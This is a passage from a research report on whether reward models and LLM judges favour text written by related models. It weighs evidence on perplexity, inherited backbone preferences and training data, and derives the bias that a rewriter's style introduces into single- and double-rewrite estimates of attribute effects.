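This result does not rule out the slight preference that Malik and colleagues found, partly because the two studies measured different things. Panel-relative likelihood is a poor measure of family style because each model's relatives are also on the panel. If all the Qwen models assign a text high likelihood, they raise the median that each is compared against, which cancels part of what they share. Malik and colleagues also used answers written by the backbones or their close relatives, whereas a text can be relatively likely under Qwen3-8B without closely resembling its usual answers.

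Another weakness of the correlations is that better texts may be more likely under some language models than others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might assign relatively high probability to good answers, which would explain why the results for it are similar across five very different reward models.

Second, each prompt supplies only two of the 4,800 texts, so nearly all the comparisons are between answers to different prompts. Training on preference pairs does not determine whether an answer about cooking should score higher than one about algebra. If Qwen predicts algebra relatively well and a reward model happens to give algebra answers high scores, the correlation would be positive even if style had no effect on the reward. Fein and colleagues similarly warn that a correction can remove the correlation between length and reward across all prompts but leave one among answers to the same prompt.

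They also classify style sensitivity as a bias that resists simple correction, but their evidence is mixed. A linear classifier given the reward models' internal activations detected style with a score between 0.66 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After they removed one direction from the activations, the score fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. Most of what the classifier could detect therefore seems to lie along that direction, as they expect of a bias that is easy to correct.

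### Overrating an unrelated model

Neither study had an outside standard for how good the answers were. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, took one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, and the ratings of two models imply how often people should prefer one to the other:

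$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{Elo}_R - \text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

Here $O$ is the model under examination and $R$ is a reference model. Zhu and colleagues compared this expected win rate with $\hat{P}(O)$, the win rate according to a reward model's scores on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts. Their measure of the disagreement, the mismatch degree, is

$$\text{MD} = \left| \frac{\hat{P}(O) - P(O)}{\max(P(O),\, 1 - P(O))} \right|.$$

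The most overrated model was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained further on preference pairs. Its Elo rating was 1216 and the reference model, GPT-4o-mini, had a rating of 1272, so people should prefer the Gemma model's answers to GPT-4o-mini's about 42% of the time. The last column of the table gives the win rate that each reward model's mismatch degree implies.

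| Reward model | Backbone family | Mismatch degree | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama | 0.639 | 79% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | Llama | 0.554 | 74% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Mistral | 0.528 | 73% |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | Llama | 0.508 | 71% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b-0613 | Qwen | 0.162 | 51% |

None of these reward models has a Gemma backbone, so inherited weights cannot explain why they overrate a Gemma model. Belonging to the Gemma family does not explain most of it either, since the mismatch degree for the ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it was only 0.155 with the first Skywork reward model in the table. Most of the overrating seems to come from the extra preference training.

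Zhu and colleagues found the same tendency when they scored answers from all 228 language models on AlpacaEval. Many of the 60 models with the highest rewards were small ones that had also gone through preference optimization, and they outranked much stronger commercial models. Zhu and colleagues suspect a common cause in these models' training methods or data, but they did not test for a link through training data.

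They also tested the Skywork reward model on its own backbone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had the smallest mismatch (0.032) of the six models they compared with GPT-4o-mini. Based on Elo ratings, it should win about 37% of comparisons, and its win rate under the reward model was within about 2 percentage points of that. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the second smallest mismatch, at 0.048. If the reward model strongly favored related models, it would have overrated both.

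This is evidence against a large preference, though a small one could still exist. Elo ratings are an imperfect standard because they come from other prompts and people's votes may depend on style. The mismatch also depends on the reference model. If the reward model overrates GPT-4o-mini by as much as it overrates Llama, the errors cancel.

The SimPO model's mismatch varied with the type of prompt, from 0.322 for math and reasoning to 0.538 for creative writing and 0.894 for factual questions. A single average may therefore hide large differences between datasets.

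Some of the preference was associated with formatting. Zhu and colleagues had the SimPO model and GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 prompts, and the Skywork reward model chose between their answers. Emojis appeared 357 times in the chosen answers and 150 times in the rejected ones, and bold text was about 25% more frequent in the chosen ones. These counts do not show that formatting caused the preference, because the SimPO model's answers may differ from GPT-4o-mini's in many other ways.

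Zhu and colleagues reduced the bias by subtracting a constant from the SimPO model's rewards until its win rate matched the expected one. They then retrained the reward model on the corrected preferences, which reduced the mismatch degree from 0.639 to 0.03. Retraining on a dataset of real votes from Chatbot Arena reduced it only to 0.459, perhaps because such datasets contain few comparisons with the overrated model.

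### Narrower tests

Christian and colleagues compared existing reward models and found that those based on Llama preferred words related to agency, such as achievement and independence, while those based on Gemma preferred words related to communion, such as warmth and connection. They also trained their own reward models on different backbones, with identical data and settings, to trace how the backbone's values carry over. The backbone thus affects what a reward model favors, but a preference for certain values doesn't establish a preference for text by a related model.

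A reward model can also learn to distinguish human writing from model writing. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a small reward model for image captions learned this distinction from pairs that included captions by the model it was meant to evaluate. On a benchmark where models had written both responses, the learned signal tended to favor the wrong one. The experiment did not compare related and unrelated models.

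In the most direct recent null result, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that language models prompted to choose between texts showed no detectable extra preference for their own. Like other findings about LLM judges, this may not hold for reward models.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the response that suits a particular user. The models' preferences persisted after the responses were paraphrased, which suggests that the scores depended more on content than on surface wording. But the test records only which of two responses scores higher, so it would not detect a paraphraser's style raising both scores equally.

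## Why would a reward model favour text from a related model?

There are four main explanations for the slight preference that Malik and colleagues found. The related model's text may simply be better. It may have low perplexity for the reward model's backbone, meaning the backbone predicts it well, and the reward model may favor such text. The reward model may have inherited preferences from the backbone's probabilities. Or its preference data may have favored the style of certain models. So far the evidence supports inheritance and preference data better than perplexity, but most of it comes from LLM judges, single-word answers and search systems, not from reward models scoring whole responses.

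The explanations differ in what should happen when researchers change the backbone or the preference data.

| Explanation | New backbone, same data | Same backbone, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Better text | Preference stays | Preference stays |
| Low perplexity | Preference changes | Preference mostly stays |
| Inheritance from the backbone | Preference changes | Preference stays, but may fade with more data |
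| Preference data | Preference stays | Preference changes |

In the tests by Malik and colleagues, reward models trained on the same data still preferred their own backbone's answers, which points to perplexity or inheritance. But training on the Tulu data also raised the ranks of Tulu's answers, as the data explanation predicts, so more than one explanation may be right.

### Better text

An evaluator that prefers a related model's answers is not biased if those answers are better. Tasks with checkable answers can show whether the preference comes from bias or from better answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Twelve models from five families wrote programs and then acted as LLM judges. Each judge saw a program and one test, and predicted whether the program would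 pass. Running the program gives the correct answer.

Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that a program really failed, so a judge that predicted a pass was wrong no matter who wrote the program. They then calculated

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{error rate on the judge's own programs}}{\text{average error rate on unrelated models' programs}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The measure extends the one in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which showed that some self-preference on checkable tasks is justified because the judge's own answers are better.

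GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio, at 20.15. It wrongly passed its own programs on 38.0% of failed tests (128 of 337), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. It also favored programs by the related model gpt-oss-120b, with a ratio of 11.91. Most other judges had much lower ratios, such as 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B.

A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio even without bias. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.45 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude Sonnet's, and 12.33 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as Qwen's. Each comparison rests on fewer than 250 tests, so the figures are uncertain, but the lower ends of the 95% intervals were 3.07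 and 6.45.

Unjustified self-preference can also come from a model's errors rather than its style. A model that misreads a programming problem will write a faulty program, and may misread the problem the same way when it judges that program. Models in the same family may share such errors. This probably matters little when a rewriter changes only the tone of a text, but it could matter more when the rewriter lengthens an answer and adds a false claim that the related reward model fails to notice.

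For open-ended questions, which have no tests to run, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had LLM judges from four families compare the same answers. For each of 194 prompts, each of the four judges compared the answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers, so the design measures only family preference.

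An answer received 1 point if the judge chose it in both orders and 0 if the judge chose the other one both times. If the judge chose a different answer in each order, both answers received half a point. The table shows the average points for each family's answers. The last column is a simpler measure that compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three.

| Family | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges | Difference between judges | Simpler measure |
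|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three, mixes answer quality with bias. The Qwen answers were the strongest overall and the Yi answers the weakest, so Qwen looks strongly biased by this measure and Yi not at all. A judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2, so the Qwen judge, which gave its own family 0.620, gave the others an average of (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460, a difference of 0.160. Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers removes the effect of quality, and Qwen and Yi then show the same preference for their own families. This preference averages 6.7 percentage points across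 the four families, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

Malik and colleagues compared ranks across reward models for the same reason. In either design, better text explains a family preference only if related evaluators are better at recognizing what makes it good. Awuni and colleagues tested this explanation against human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons. Adding the human verdict to a statistical model of the judges' choices barely changed the same-family coefficient, from 0.370 to 0.382. The two annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the answers they compared, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

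### Low perplexity

The perplexity explanation began in research on LLM judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) had eight models judge pairs of Chatbot Arena answers that people had voted on. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-percentage-point gap was the largest among the eight models.

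Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favor familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they tested the idea on the other six judges, all older open models. Four of these favored the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. For a given gap in perplexity, these four judges' preferences depended little on whether one of the answers was their own. All six also gave their own answers lower perplexity on average. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is essentially a preference for low perplexity.

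This conclusion has two weaknesses. It could not be tested on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. And oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four judges that favored low-perplexity text, slightly underrated its own answers, so a preference for predictable text doesn't always produce self-preference.

If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the preference should disappear among texts of similar perplexity. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open judges, splitting the outputs each judge assessed into four groups by perplexity. In the lowest-perplexity group, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61. It was 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 0.94 on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions such as avoiding commas.

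The LiveCodeBench result is evidence against the strong version of the claim, while the other two show little or no self-preference left to explain. The test is also coarse, because a quarter of all outputs covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own programs may still have been more predictable than the others in the group. In the other three groups, judges had too few outputs of their own for reliable estimates.

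Awuni and colleagues measured perplexity more finely, using the average log probability per token that each judge gave to the first 400 characters of an answer. This was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When they added this measure to a statistical model that already controlled for quality, style and length, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Being from the judge's family then raised an answer's odds of winning by 12%, compared with 35% before. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

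This shows that family preference and perplexity are closely associated, but Awuni and colleagues do not claim that perplexity causes 61% of the preference. Coefficients in this kind of model can shift when a variable is added, even if the variable explains nothing. A family's answers also have low perplexity for its judge partly because they share the family's style, so perplexity may simply measure relatedness more precisely than the family name does. The coefficient would then fall even if judges responded to the style itself and not to its predictability. A better test would change an answer's predictability while keeping its quality fixed.

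Judges may also recognize their own text. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they correctly recognized, and 0.72 for those they did not. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). Recognition may not cause the difference, because a judge may be more likely to claim a program as its own if it rates the program as correct.

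### Why results for judges may not apply to reward models

An LLM judge produces its verdict through the same output layer it uses to predict text. A reward model usually has only a scoring head, and its training adjusts the backbone to predict preferences. This training does not require the network to remain good at predicting text, so a response's low perplexity under the original backbone may not affect the finished reward model's score.

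Judges and reward models also do different tasks. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they checked individual answers against criteria. A reward model scores each response separately, so it may behave more like a judge that sees one answer at a time. Researchers can't ask a reward model whether it wrote a text, but Fein and colleagues detected some information about style in reward models' activations.

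Other differences could make a preference easier to see in reward models. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues studied, judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed. These cases count as ties, which hides any family preference in them. Reward models do not have this problem, and their numerical scores can also reveal differences too small to change a verdict.

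Search systems are a closer parallel in some ways. A dense retriever converts a query and a document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how well they match. Like a reward model, it usually starts as a pretrained language model and then learns to give scores. Several retrievers rank a language model's rewrite of a document above the human original, even though the two mean the same thing.

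Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, argue that low perplexity causes this preference. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. Rewrites made at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE scored them higher. On each of three datasets, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8.

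The rewrites might still differ slightly in meaning, so Wang and colleagues also used a method from economics, instrumental variables. It uses only the part of the variation in perplexity that comes from a document's source, human or language model. With a single yes-or-no source, the estimate amounts to

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\text{average score of rewrites} - \text{average score of originals}}{\text{average perplexity of rewrites} - \text{average perplexity of originals}}.$$

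If rewriting raised the average score by 0.5 and lowered the average perplexity by 10, the estimated effect would be −0.05 per unit of perplexity. Across six retrievers and three datasets, 10 of the 18 estimates were statistically significant, all of them negative.

The calculation attributes the whole change in score to perplexity. This is correct only if rewriting affects the score in no other way, but a rewrite also introduces the rewriter's vocabulary and sentence structure. If the retriever responded to those, the formula would still attribute their effect to perplexity. The estimates therefore show that rewriting tends to raise scores, but not why.

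Wang and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that changing a document's embedding to make its words more predictable raises its relevance score. They assume that the score comes from matching the averaged embeddings of a query and a document, and that fine-tuning preserves the link between embeddings and predicted words. The proof does not cover a reward model with a scoring head on the last token, which computes its score differently.

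A later test did not support the perplexity explanation. Wang and colleagues had measured perplexity with BERT, the language model many retrievers start from, instead of with each retriever. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reattached BERT's word-predicting layer to the retrievers. For pairs of a human passage and its rewrite, they counted how often the passage with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. The rates were close to the 50% expected by chance, and often lower. For the retriever Contriever, the rate on a dataset of scientific claims was 42.2% before fine-tuning on relevance labels and 46.1% after. The reattached layer may have fitted the retrained network poorly, which would make these perplexities unreliable.

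### Preferences inherited from the backbone

The best evidence of inheritance comes from actual reward models. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model had scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, had scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

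The backbones differ in the same way. When asked about the greatest thing, Llama 3.2 3B ranks words related to agency higher than Gemma 2 2B does, while Gemma ranks words related to communion higher. The difference appears in both the pretrained and assistant versions, so it goes back to pretraining.

Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_1$ produces a model $\pi_2$ that gives a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

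$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly it counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \pi_2(y \mid x) - \log \pi_1(y \mid x)\right] + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt. For any two language models, the difference in log probability can therefore serve as an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first model into the second.

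In practice, the raw difference in log probability is largest for tokens that neither model would ever use. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference is 6.9. For a word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, it is only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities. The common word then scores 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44, and the rare token scores almost zero.

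When Gemma 2 2B was the first model and Llama 3.2 3B the second, "Freedom" had the highest implicit reward (0.50) among 85,517 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest (−0.39), just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Preference training weakens these inherited values but does not necessarily remove them. Christian and colleagues trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In separate runs on another dataset, largely overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that many did not close the gap between Qwen-based reward models and those based on Llama and Gemma.

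A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method kept the backbone's word-predicting layer and its ability to generate text. This may have helped preserve the backbone's preferences, although Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments are needed to confirm this. If it did, reward models of this type would resemble LLM judges more closely than reward models with only a scoring head do.

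An inherited preference for certain words could plausibly lead a reward model to favour some of what a related model writes, though not necessarily all of it. Suppose a Llama model rewrites a text to sound more positive and chooses words about success and freedom, while a Gemma model chooses words about warmth and friendship. A Llama-based reward model might give the Llama rewrite a higher score because of the words it contains, regardless of how predictable the text is.

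Like the implicit reward, the panel-relative likelihood that Fein and colleagues used compares a text's log probability under different models, so it provides a rough test for whole responses. If reward models inherited the implicit reward, their scores should rise with the panel-relative likelihood for their own backbone. But three of the four correlations were only weakly positive, and the fourth was slightly negative. It is well established that reward models inherit some values, but any inherited preference for the backbone's overall style seems to be weak.

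### Preferences learned from the training data

A reward model can also learn to favor a style because people or LLM judges chose it more often in the preference data. Suppose they choose responses in one model's style over equally good alternatives 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the training loss is lowest when the preferred style scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher. The reward model may then apply this advantage to any text in that style, including rewrites.

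Experiments on retrievers show that training data can matter a lot. Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned Contriever on different data and searched a collection of human passages and Llama 2 rewrites of them. The table shows how often each version of the correct passage came first on the NQ320K question set.

| Fine-tuning data | Human version first | Rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO, a large general search dataset | 25.9% | 32.5% |
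| NQ320K with human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| NQ320K with Llama 2 rewrites | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The starting model was the same in every row, so the reversals must come from fine-tuning. The last two rows use the same questions and differ mainly in whether the passages were human originals or rewrites. However, one of the four retrievers that Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned on the NQ320K rewrites still favored the human versions.

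Training on MS MARCO shifted Contriever towards rewrites, even though the dataset did not consist of rewrites. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. The passages that annotators marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, and so does text by language models. A retriever that learns to treat such surface features as signs of relevance will also favor text by language models.

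Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the irrelevant passages used in training. One version used passages that annotators had marked as relevant to other questions, so the relevant and irrelevant passages should have had similar surface features. On a scale from −1 (only language models' text near the top) to 1 (only human text), this version's average preference was −0.023. When the irrelevant passages came from a search of the whole collection, the average was −0.109, a preference for language models' text almost five times as strong. The first version was also worse at finding relevant passages, so the training data had changed in more than surface features.

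Perplexity may be only a small part of what the retrievers learned. Over 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with the relevance score was between −0.033 and −0.021. The explanation from data therefore doesn't depend on perplexity. Any feature more common in preferred text could have the same effect.

One source of such features in reward models is the use of LLM judges to label preference data. Li and colleagues found that LLM judges favor models trained on data the judge generated, a problem they call preference leakage. A reward model can then learn the judge's bias from its labels. Suppose a judge chooses a related model's answers 56.7% of the time when unrelated judges would be evenly split, a preference of the average size that Awuni and colleagues found. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score that model's style ln(0.567/0.433) ≈ 0.27 points higher.

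This advantage would go to models related to the judge, whatever the reward model's backbone. It could also help explain why, as Zhu and colleagues found, reward models from several families overrate the same language model. Data can produce a preference for the backbone's own style only if the data also favor that style, as the Tulu data may.

A reward model can also be related to a rewriter through its training data, which makes it harder to choose an unrelated rewriter. If GPT-4 favoured its own style when it graded training data for FsfairX, that reward model could score GPT-4o's rewrites too high, even though FsfairX is built on Llama.

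## When does the rewriter's style change the measured effect?

A single-rewrite estimate usually includes some of the increase in reward score caused by the rewriter's style. A double-rewrite estimate removes this increase if it is the same size whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute. Otherwise, the difference stays in the estimate, and collecting more data does not remove it.

### The size of the error

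The following derivation, which is original to this report, gives the size of the error. Let $r$ be the reward of an original and $t$ the true effect of the attribute. When the rewriter adds the attribute, it also replaces some of the original's style with its own, which changes the reward by $b_1$. When it removes the attribute, the change due to style is $b_0$. Both are positive if the reward model scores the rewriter's style higher than the original's. A second rewrite may shift the reward a little further, by $a$, because the rewriter applies its style again.

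| | Original without the attribute | Original with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the original | $r$ | $r$ |
| Reward of the first rewrite | $r + t + b_1$ | $r - t + b_0$ |
| Reward of the second rewrite | $r + b_0 + a$ | $r + b_1 + a$ |
| Single-rewrite difference | $t + b_1$ | $t - b_0$ |
| Double-rewrite difference | $t + (b_1 - b_0) - a$ | $t + (b_1 - b_0) + a$ |

Each difference is the reward with the attribute minus the reward without it. In a single-rewrite test, a liking for the rewriter's style therefore makes the attribute look better when the rewriter adds it and worse when the rewriter removes it. If a share $p_0$ of the originals lack the attribute and a share $p_1$ have it, the averages are

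$$\text{single: } t + p_0 b_1 - p_1 b_0$$

$$\text{double: } t + (b_1 - b_0) + (p_1 - p_0)\,a.$$

Suppose the true effect is 0.20. The style shift is 0.50 when the rewriter adds the attribute and 0.35 when it removes it, and a second pass adds 0.05. The estimates below assume that 80% of the originals lack the attribute.

| | Originals without the attribute (80%) | Originals with the attribute (20%) | Average |
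|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 | 0.53 |
| Double rewrite | 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40 | 0.32 |

The single-rewrite average is more than two and a half times the true effect. For originals with the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate has the wrong sign, because removing the attribute raised the reward although the attribute itself increases it. The double-rewrite average is much closer but still 60% too high. The direction gap, $b_1 - b_0$, adds 0.15 to this average, and the second-pass shift subtracts 0.03 because most of the originals lack the attribute. If the style shift were 0.50 in both directions and a second pass added nothing, the double-rewrite average would be exactly 0.20 and the single-rewrite average would be 0.50.

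The result also depends on the share of originals that have the attribute. If half of them had it, the single-rewrite average would be 0.275 and the double-rewrite average 0.35, so the single-rewrite average would be closer to the truth. With equal groups, a constant shift cancels even without a second rewrite, and only half of the direction gap remains. But the shift cancels this way only if it is the same for both groups of originals, which is unlikely if, say, the negative reviews contain more typos. A double-rewrite difference compares two rewrites of the same original, so a shift that affects both rewrites equally cancels even if its size varies between originals.

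If a rewriter's style generally raises the reward, adding a supposedly rewarded behavior should raise the reward more reliably than removing it lowers the reward. *RewardExplainer* compared eight ways of explaining three reward models and counted how often each kind of edit moved the reward in the expected direction. Additions succeeded more often in 21 of the 24 combinations, though usually by only a few percentage points (65.3% against 58.6% in one of the larger gaps). These results fit a positive style shift, but two other differences could also explain them: the additions and removals started from different responses, and the rewriter carried out removals less well.

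### RATE's assumptions and theorem

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct under two assumptions. They describe a response with three variables: the target attribute $W$, the features $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and the features $\xi$ that it may change (such as grammar). A rewriter's style belongs to $\xi$.

The first assumption is that a rewrite draws its new $\xi$ at random from a distribution that does not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may correct typos always or only sometimes, as long as it corrects them equally often when making a text positive and when making it negative. The second is that the reward is a sum of two separate parts:

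$$R = R_{W,Z}(X, W, Z) + R_\xi(X, \xi).$$

A given style is then worth the same number of points whether or not the text has the attribute.

The proof is short. Let $\tilde{\xi}$ stand for the features that a rewrite introduces. For an original with the attribute, the expected double-rewrite difference is

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) + E\,R_\xi(x,\tilde{\xi})\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + E\,R_\xi(x,\tilde{\xi})\big].$$

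Both rewrites come from the same distribution, so the two terms with $\tilde{\xi}$ are equal and cancel, leaving only the effect of the attribute. The table shows how the assumptions correspond to the errors derived above.

| Assumption | What it rules out | Error it sets to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A second rewrite carries more of the rewriter's style than a first | $a$ |
| 1 | The rewriter writes differently when adding than when removing | The part of $b_1 - b_0$ due to different writing |
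| 2 | The reward model values the same style differently with and without the attribute | The rest of $b_1 - b_0$ |

The theorem states that, under these assumptions, the double-rewrite estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased and their typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many originals halve the error. The theorem also requires bounded rewards, independently drawn originals and some originals of each kind. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer. If there is a direction gap, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of $t + (b_1 - b_0)$.

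The second-pass shift is probably the smaller problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The models soon alternated between two similar versions, and each paraphrase became easier to predict from the one before it. This also held when several models took turns and predictability was measured with Llama-3-8B. A second rewrite is therefore not quite a fresh draw from the same distribution as the first. But Tripto and colleagues found that most of a paraphraser's effect on authorship came from the first pass, which suggests $a$ is small. $a$ also cancels from the average when half of the originals have the attribute.

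### What the typo test shows

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel and had FsfairX score the reviews.

In one example, 30% of the words have typos. The original starts with a vowel and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to start with a consonant and also corrects the typos, which raises the score to −5.6. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again, and the score stays at −5.6. The single-rewrite difference is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as though the reward model strongly penalized initial vowels, while the double-rewrite difference is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

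In the full results, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero as the share of words with typos rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. This is good evidence that double rewriting removes a constant shift, even a large one.

The test was almost certain not to have a direction gap, so its result is not evidence about one. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever letter the review should start with. Changing the first word takes about as much rewriting in either direction, and there is no reason to expect a reward model to penalize typos more heavily in reviews that start with a vowel. The shifts $b_1$ and $b_0$ are therefore equal by design.

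Two further tests varied the mix of originals. In one, the attribute was helpfulness, and helpful responses became increasingly likely to be complex as well. The double-rewrite estimate for the reward model ArmoRM stayed nearly constant while the naive one rose. Reber and colleagues suggest that errors that fail to cancel would make the estimate sensitive to correlations like this one. But a direction gap need not make it sensitive, because it adds the same amount to the estimate for every original. The estimate could therefore stay constant and still be, for example, 0.15 too high.

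The other test comes closer to detecting a gap. It measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be about zero, and the double-rewrite estimate was near zero. A rewriter's style may well differ between lengthening a text and shortening one, but style should have little effect on a classifier trained only to recognize sentiment. Its effect on the score may therefore have been close to zero in both directions. A reward model trained on general preferences could behave differently.

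### When a direction gap is likely

Some of the shift a rewriter causes is probably constant across texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of essays with edits by three language models. People made smaller changes in varied directions, while all three models moved the essays in the same direction. Double rewriting should remove such a shift if the shift doesn't depend on the attribute.

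The rewriter's style may change the measured effect when the attribute is length. A rewriter can shorten a text just by deleting words, but to lengthen one it has to write new words. In the training data for *MixDetect*, a detector that scores AI editing word by word, an inserted word counts as an edit of the greatest possible strength, while a deleted word leaves nothing to label. On new texts, without seeing the originals, the detector gave inserted words an average strength of 0.82, compared with 0.59 for words that the editor had replaced with close equivalents. If a reward model gives higher scores to the rewriter's style, $b_1$ should therefore exceed $b_0$, and the double-rewrite estimate would overstate the value of length.

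GPT-4o also rewords text when it shortens it, though. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o expanded a forum answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching from about 70 words to nearly 120, adding phrases such as "a certain level of stress or tension". Asked to shorten the result, it wrote a tidier version of about 55 words instead of restoring the original sentences. ArmoRM scored the original 0.113, the expanded version 0.127 and the shortened version 0.138. Length therefore seems to raise the score in the single-rewrite comparison (expanded minus original, +0.013) but lower it in the double-rewrite comparison (expanded minus shortened, −0.011).

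The first and third texts are both short versions of the same answer, so the change in reward between them gives a rough measure of the style shift. Reber and colleagues print eight other forum answers with their scores, which allow the same comparison. After two rewrites, all four short answers scored higher, by 0.025 on average. Two of the four long answers scored higher and two lower, with an average change of −0.009.

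There are two possible explanations. ArmoRM may reward GPT-4o's style more in short answers than in long ones. That would mean a direction gap of about −0.03, far larger in magnitude than the average double-rewrite difference of 0.002 for the eight answers. Or the short originals may have been written more carelessly, so that any rewrite would have improved them more, in which case the double-rewrite estimate could still be correct. One of them begins without a capital letter and repeats the word "first". Eight examples are too few to decide between the two explanations.

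Asking for more helpful text may also bring out the rewriter's default style. In another of the printed examples, GPT-4o reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this more helpful again, it replied "Certainly!" and asked for more details, as if the sentence were a message from a user. In a second example, about clock changes in British Columbia, the more helpful version begins "Thank you for sharing your thoughts on this matter." Neither of the less helpful versions sounds like a chatbot. The reward fell when GPT-4o made the text more helpful again, from 0.047 to 0.040 in the first example and from 0.112 to 0.087 in the second, so a direction gap can also make an attribute look worse than it is.

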